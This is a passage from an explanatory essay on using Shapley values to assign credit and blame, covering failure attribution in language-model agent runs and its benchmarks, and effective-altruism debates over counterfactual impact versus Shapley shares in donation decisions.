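But their rule would rarely reuse anything from a language-model agent's run. The agent's situation includes the whole conversation so far, so if one word changes at an early step, no later situation exactly matches the record. Everything after that word would have to be rerun, much as in Shah's method. Shah notes that keeping the same randomness across diverging conversations is difficult and leaves it for future work.

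In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose, but have not tested, a compromise for teams of language models that treats whole agents as the players. The method would replay the record until the first turn of an agent outside the coalition, then generate the remaining messages with fixed random seeds. Fixing the seed makes a replay repeatable, but if the prompt changes, using the same seed does not necessarily hold chance constant.

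Replaying is also harder outside a simulation. Shah notes that commercial language models can give different answers to identical prompts even at their most predictable setting, so the software reports how often a replay reproduces the original actions. The demonstrations use mock tools because a real refund might be impossible to undo. Liu and Li (2026) also list hidden information and changing external services as obstacles to accurate replay in their survey, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*.

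### How well can a reader find the faulty step?

Most methods of failure attribution avoid these difficulties because a language model or a smaller classifier predicts the faulty step from the record of the run, without replaying anything. Researchers usually test these methods on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 language-model agent systems. In each run, people marked the responsible agent and the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake that caused the failure.

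Shah motivates the replay method by citing a best accuracy of about 14 per cent for naming the exact step on Who&When, but that figure is now out of date. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) compared their method with ten others in November 2026. Their method first selects steps connected by handoffs between agents or by repeated details, such as the same number. Its best result was 46.7 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 it reached 46.2 per cent, while giving that model the whole record and asking for the faulty step achieved 28.3 per cent. On LongRCA, a benchmark whose runs average 156 steps, the method's best accuracy was 23.6 per cent.

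Much higher figures come from benchmarks with planted errors. For Who&When Pro, researchers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, as *ReCast* (2026) explains. The cause is therefore known from an actual intervention. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a simple classifier on words and fragments of words, and tested it on planted and natural failures:

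| Benchmark | Failures | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | 6,257 planted | 90.9 per cent |
| CatchBench | 126 natural | 37.5 per cent |
| TraceElephant | 218 natural | 27.1 per cent |

Even with planted errors, the classifier found only 49 per cent of the errors when the failures came from a type of agent system that was not in its training data. Always choosing the last step did equally well.

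*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows why planted errors can be easy to find. In two of the systems in Who&When Pro, a classifier that saw only one step's reasoning at a time found 95 to 100 per cent of the errors. In one of these systems, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped after the planted error. Language models trained on this system's labels scored almost 100 per cent, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps.

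Methods can also rank differently on planted errors than on natural failures. On another benchmark, a classifier that read only the current step found 66 per cent of the planted errors, compared with 48 per cent for the language model GPT-4.1. On natural failures, the classifier found 20 per cent and GPT-4.1 found 55 per cent.

Labels for natural failures are less certain. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that annotators usually judge from the record which step caused the failure, without rerunning the agent to check. A replay that contradicts a label could therefore be right. Methods can also disagree because they look for different things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step, whose correction would have avoided the failure, from the origin, where the run first went off course. Shah's point of commitment is the last step at which a new decision could have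 helped. In the example with the wrong year, the failure would be attributed to the planner under Who&When and to the checker under Shah's rule.

Shah tested the method's accuracy only on artificial models with planted causes, and Li and colleagues used simulated tasks where they knew which actions mattered. Such tests are necessary because their right answers are known. Replay methods are also less vulnerable to the giveaways that Xu and Gao found, because they measure outcomes instead of reading the text. But accuracy on an artificial run with three steps and a clear-cut failure is weak evidence of accuracy on a conversation with 156 steps, where each coalition needs many compute-intensive replays.

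### Failures that began outside the agent

If only the agent's steps are players, the agent gets all the blame even when something else went wrong. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) studies simulated agents that resolve payment problems. In one case, a customer's payment had gone through, but the message confirming it never arrived. The agent checked repeatedly, saw no payment and passed the case on, which cost the merchant $28.

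A method that could change only the agent's actions attributed the whole $28 loss to the agent's decision not to ship the goods immediately, even though the agent had no evidence of payment at that point. Sharma then treated the faults in message delivery as the players. The Shapley value assigned $14 to the missing message and $14 to a change in the order of the bank's messages. Both faults were needed to cause the loss, as with the two keys of the safe, so correcting either would have prevented it.

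Sharma tested seven methods on 545 cases with planted causes. In 365 of them, the cause was one or two delivery faults. The method limited to the agent's steps never found these causes and wrongly attributed $114,383 in losses to the agent. Correcting one fault at a time failed in every case where two faults were each sufficient to cause the loss, but found the cause in the others. The Shapley value found the cause in every case, but so did a search for the smallest set of faults whose correction removes the loss. The search needed an average of 2.3 replays per case, compared with 280 for the Shapley value. The search is therefore better for an engineer who only wants to know what to repair, while the Shapley value is useful for dividing the loss.

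These agents were fixed programs, not language models, so every replay was exact. Resampling them would always give the same action, so the method limited to the agent's steps had to substitute different actions and was not a reproduction of Shah's. Shah's software can replace a tool's result, so an investigator could extend its Shapley calculation to include faulty results as players. A message that never arrived is harder to include, because the record of the agent's run may not show that anyone sent it.

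## Shares of credit and the choice of what to do

Courts and engineers divide credit or blame for an outcome after it has happened, but a donor has to choose what to fund beforehand. Donors also rarely achieve anything alone. Someone who pays for a mosquito net relies on the researchers who tested it, the charity that delivers it and the family that hangs it up. In effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to find how to do the most good, donors usually measure their impact by the but-for difference, which they call counterfactual impact. Some members want to use the Shapley value instead.

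### The case for shares

In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) argues that but-for differences mislead people who work together. In one example, the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) spends $1 million on nets, which persuades the Gates Foundation to add $400,000. Without AMF, Gates would have spent that money on something half as valuable. AMF's but-for difference is therefore $1.2 million and Gates's is $400,000. These add up to $1.6 million, but the two achieved only $1.4 million together. The Shapley value gives AMF $1.1 million and Gates $300,000.

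Another example comes from the discussion of an earlier essay, *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit. Projects Q and R each cost $1,000 and produce 10 units.

| Choice | Total benefit | But-for difference of each donor | Shapley value of each donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fund P | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
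| One funds Q, the other R | 20 | 10 | 10 |

If both donors choose the row with the larger but-for difference, they fund P and produce 15 units, whereas choosing the row with the larger Shapley value produces 20. The gap can be wider in a bigger group. Sempere imagines twenty people who can each either join a joint project that needs all of them and is worth 100 units, or produce 10 units alone. Each person's but-for difference is 100 in the project and 10 alone, so if they all go by that measure, they join the project and produce 100 units. Each person's Shapley value is only 5 in the project and 10 alone, so if they go by Shapley values, they all work alone and produce 200.

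Defenders of the but-for difference reply that a donor has to work out what the others would do, as *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) argues about a similar case. If Bob is going to fund R, Alice's $1,000 achieves nothing at P, so she should fund Q. If Bob will fund P whatever she does, she should fund P too, because the total is then 15 rather than 10. Alice and Bob both end up funding P only if each expects the other to fund it. If they can talk, either one can propose switching to Q and R, which adds 5 units.

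### When the partner has already paid

Choosing the option that earns the most credit can also reduce the total benefit. Suppose Bob has already paid $1,000 towards P and can't get it back. Alice can now produce 15 units of benefit by completing P or 10 by funding Q. Her half of the credit for P is 7.5 units, while she would get all 10 for Q. If she chose Q for that reason, she would waste Bob's money and produce 5 fewer units of benefit.

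Derek Parfit raised this problem in 1984 for a simpler rule that divides a benefit equally among everyone who helped produce it. In a case that *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* quotes, four people can save 100 lives, but only if all four take part. One of them could instead save 50 lives alone. That person's equal share of the joint rescue is 25 lives, but if the other three are already committed, leaving would save 50 people and let 100 die.

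The loss can be much larger when there are many contributors. In an example from the discussion of *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, someone can complete a project worth $1 billion with an action that costs $2. If that person gets a billionth of the credit, their share is worth $1, so the action looks too expensive and the project fails.

A donor can also get credit for something that would have happened anyway. In an example from the discussion of *Effectiveness of Giving Blood*, a donor has $5,000 and two options. One programme needs only $5,000 to save three lives, and another donor is 99.9 per cent likely to provide it. The other programme would save one life, and nobody else will fund it. If both donors fund the first programme, they are like the two rock throwers, and each gets credit for 1.5 lives. That is more than the one life the donor could save through the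 second programme. But the donor's money makes a difference to the first programme only one time in a thousand, so it saves 0.003 lives there on average.

These cases contradict Sempere's general claim that donors who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar also maximise the total benefit. In his informal proof, every dollar is a separate agent, and the projects with the highest share per dollar are funded first. The proof works only if the next dollar adds the most benefit at the project with the highest share, which may be false once other donors have committed their money.

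### Who still counts as a player

One reply is to keep the Shapley value but count as players only people whose decisions are still "live". David Manheim agrees with the philosopher Toby Ord on this in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* (2023) and the discussion below it. Bob's payment then becomes part of the environment, and Alice is the only player. With one player, the Shapley value is the but-for difference, so P is worth 15 to her and Q is worth 10. Similarly, if the other donor's payment is part of the environment, the programme that would save three lives is worth 0.003 lives, and the neglected one is worth 1.

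If Bob hasn't paid yet but will certainly fund P for family reasons, Alice should treat his $1,000 as if he had already paid it.

On this reply, a donor's share depends on who counts as a player. Suppose a hospital needs 100 units of blood and 110 people give one unit each. If a donor treats the other 109 as part of the environment, that donor's share is 0, because the hospital would have had enough blood anyway. If all 110 are players, each gets 100/110, or about 0.91 units. A share of 0 is right for a donor who knows that the others will give regardless. But if all 110 reason this way and stay at home, the hospital gets no blood, and each was wrong to assume that the others would give.

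Manheim argues that large funders are often in this situation. GiveWell, which recommends charities, considers whether its grants will lead other funders to give less. Those funders also adjust to GiveWell, and they all decide again each year. A funder that seems to be the last to commit this year may therefore still influence what the others do next year.

Treating commitments as fixed can also reward whoever commits first. If Bob prefers P and knows that Alice will take his payment as given, he can pay early and draw her money away from Q, making the total 15 instead of 20. If he expected her to refuse, he might fund R instead. In a 2020 follow-up, Sempere describes this as a disagreement about decision theory. Under causal decision theory, only what an action can still change matters. Under some rival theories, how other people respond to predictions of one's actions matters too. On either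 view, Alice's reason to refuse would be the effect of refusing on what her partners do, not that her share of P is only 7.5.

### Credit and prediction

A simpler reply is to use shares only for assigning credit and to choose by expected consequences. Assigning credit divides a benefit that has already occurred, so it makes sense to require the shares to add up to that benefit. A choice depends on how the outcomes of the available options would differ, and the differences that each person makes need not add up to the total benefit.

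The Shapley value predicts the effect of an action under one particular belief about the other players. It equals a player's expected contribution if every number of partners, from none to all the other players, is equally likely, and all groups of the same size are equally likely. For Alice, this means a 50 per cent chance that Bob funds P, so her expected contribution is ½·15 = 7.5.

If Bob will fund P with probability p, Alice's $1,000 adds an expected 15p units there, compared with 10 at Q, so she should choose P if p is greater than 2/3. Once Bob has paid, p is 1, but her share of 7.5 is the value for p = 1/2. Likewise, the 1.5 lives in the earlier example would be a correct prediction if the other donor were equally likely to give or withhold the money.

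Another example shows what happens when everyone relies on the same belief. Manheim considers three teams trying to develop a vaccine, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of success. In the discussion, success is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2.

| Team | Expected benefit added | Cost | Net contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 2 | −1 |

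Each team's Shapley value is the average of the last column, 1/3. If a positive share is enough reason to take part, all three teams take part, and the expected net benefit is 1. With only one or two teams, it would be 2. Vasco Grilo, who calculated the shares, replies that a positive share only makes taking part better than doing nothing, and that teams should also consider other uses of their money. But if the cost of 2 already includes the value of those other uses, the third team still reduces the expected net benefit.

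Some of these mistakes disappear if the value function includes what each player could do instead. Suppose again that Bob has already paid for P. Alice can produce 10 units alone by funding Q, while Bob's payment produces nothing on its own. If Alice completes P, her share is ½·10 + ½·15 = 12.5. If she funds Q, it is ½·10 + ½·10 = 10. The better choice now gives her the larger share. But only the total differs between the two calculations (15 or 10), so she could have compared the totals directly.

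MichaelStJules, another commenter on Manheim's essay, argues that this is true in general, because a donor who maximises shares either makes the same choice as one who maximises expected benefit, in which case the shares are unnecessary, or makes a worse one. Manheim conceded that Shapley values were "the wrong tool" and revised the essay, but objected that telling donors to make better predictions doesn't tell them how to cooperate.

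The distinction also affects what a donor should count as the cost of a result. In an example from Sempere, an Indian state spends $60 million to vaccinate 3 million people, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that lead another 500,000 people to get vaccinated.

| How the calculation counts the state | Charity's cost per vaccination |
|---|---|
| As part of the environment | $0.20 |
| As one player | $0.40 |
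| As ten agencies, all necessary | $2.20 |

A donor considering reminders in a state with a working vaccination programme should use the $0.20 figure, however many agencies run the programme. If the programme doesn't exist yet, the donor needs the cost of the whole system, about $17 per vaccination. The donor doesn't need the $0.40 or $2.20 figure for either decision.

Predicting these effects can be difficult. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, discuss charities that try to end oppressive customs such as female genital mutilation. Little may change until enough families abandon the custom, and then almost everyone does. Past benefits per dollar are therefore a poor guide to what the next donation will achieve. Côté and Steuwer say that the Shapley value could solve this problem in principle, but that nobody knows what each possible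 group of supporters would accomplish. Predicting the effect of one donation is also hard but takes less information, because a donor needs only the probability that this donation will trigger the wider change and the size of the benefit if it does.

### Agreements made beforehand

The Shapley value can still help people decide what to do when they must agree how to share costs or rewards. Suppose two charities could hire separate lorries for $6,000 and $4,000, or share a larger one for $7,000. Sharing saves $3,000. The Shapley value splits this saving equally, so they pay $4,500 and $2,500. The expected saving is the reason to cooperate, and the Shapley value provides a way to divide the cost that leaves both charities better off than acting alone.

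In the 2020 follow-up, Sempere applies this idea to a problem GiveWell described in 2014. A donor planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. GiveWell thought SCI should get at most $6 million in total, while the donor favoured up to $8 million. If GiveWell took the donor's plan into account, it would direct $1 million less to SCI, which would end up with $6 million. If the donor kept the plan secret until others had given, SCI would get $7 million, so the donor had a reason not to be open with GiveWell.

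Sempere suggests that the two parties split the gain from cooperation equally, as the charities do with the lorry. In an example with invented valuations, a donor with $1 million gives about $0.66 million to the charity they prefer and the rest to their partner's choice. The right amounts depend on what each party would do without an agreement and how much each values the alternatives, and the parties may have a reason to misstate both.

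If three or more parties were paid their Shapley values, some of them might prefer a separate deal. Sempere considers an organisation with one vacancy and two qualified applicants who would otherwise be idle. Filling the post produces 100 units. The organisation's Shapley value is 66.7 and each applicant's is 16.7, so the organisation and one applicant would get 83.3 between them, although they could produce all 100 without the other applicant.

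Funders can also agree in advance to reward results later, which is one of the uses MichaelStJules accepts. If a funder paid Alice and Bob their but-for differences for P, it would pay 30 for a project worth 15. If either of them could have completed the project alone, the funder would pay nothing under the same rule. Paying Shapley shares would cost 15 in both cases.

But people who expect such payments will consider them when choosing what to do. A reward based on Shapley shares would pay a donor more for duplicating the programme that saves three lives than for funding the neglected one. As with the leaking pipe, someone can end up with a worse share by choosing the better action. A funder could prevent the duplication by registering commitments before work starts and refusing to reward a second donor for a programme that another has already agreed to fund.
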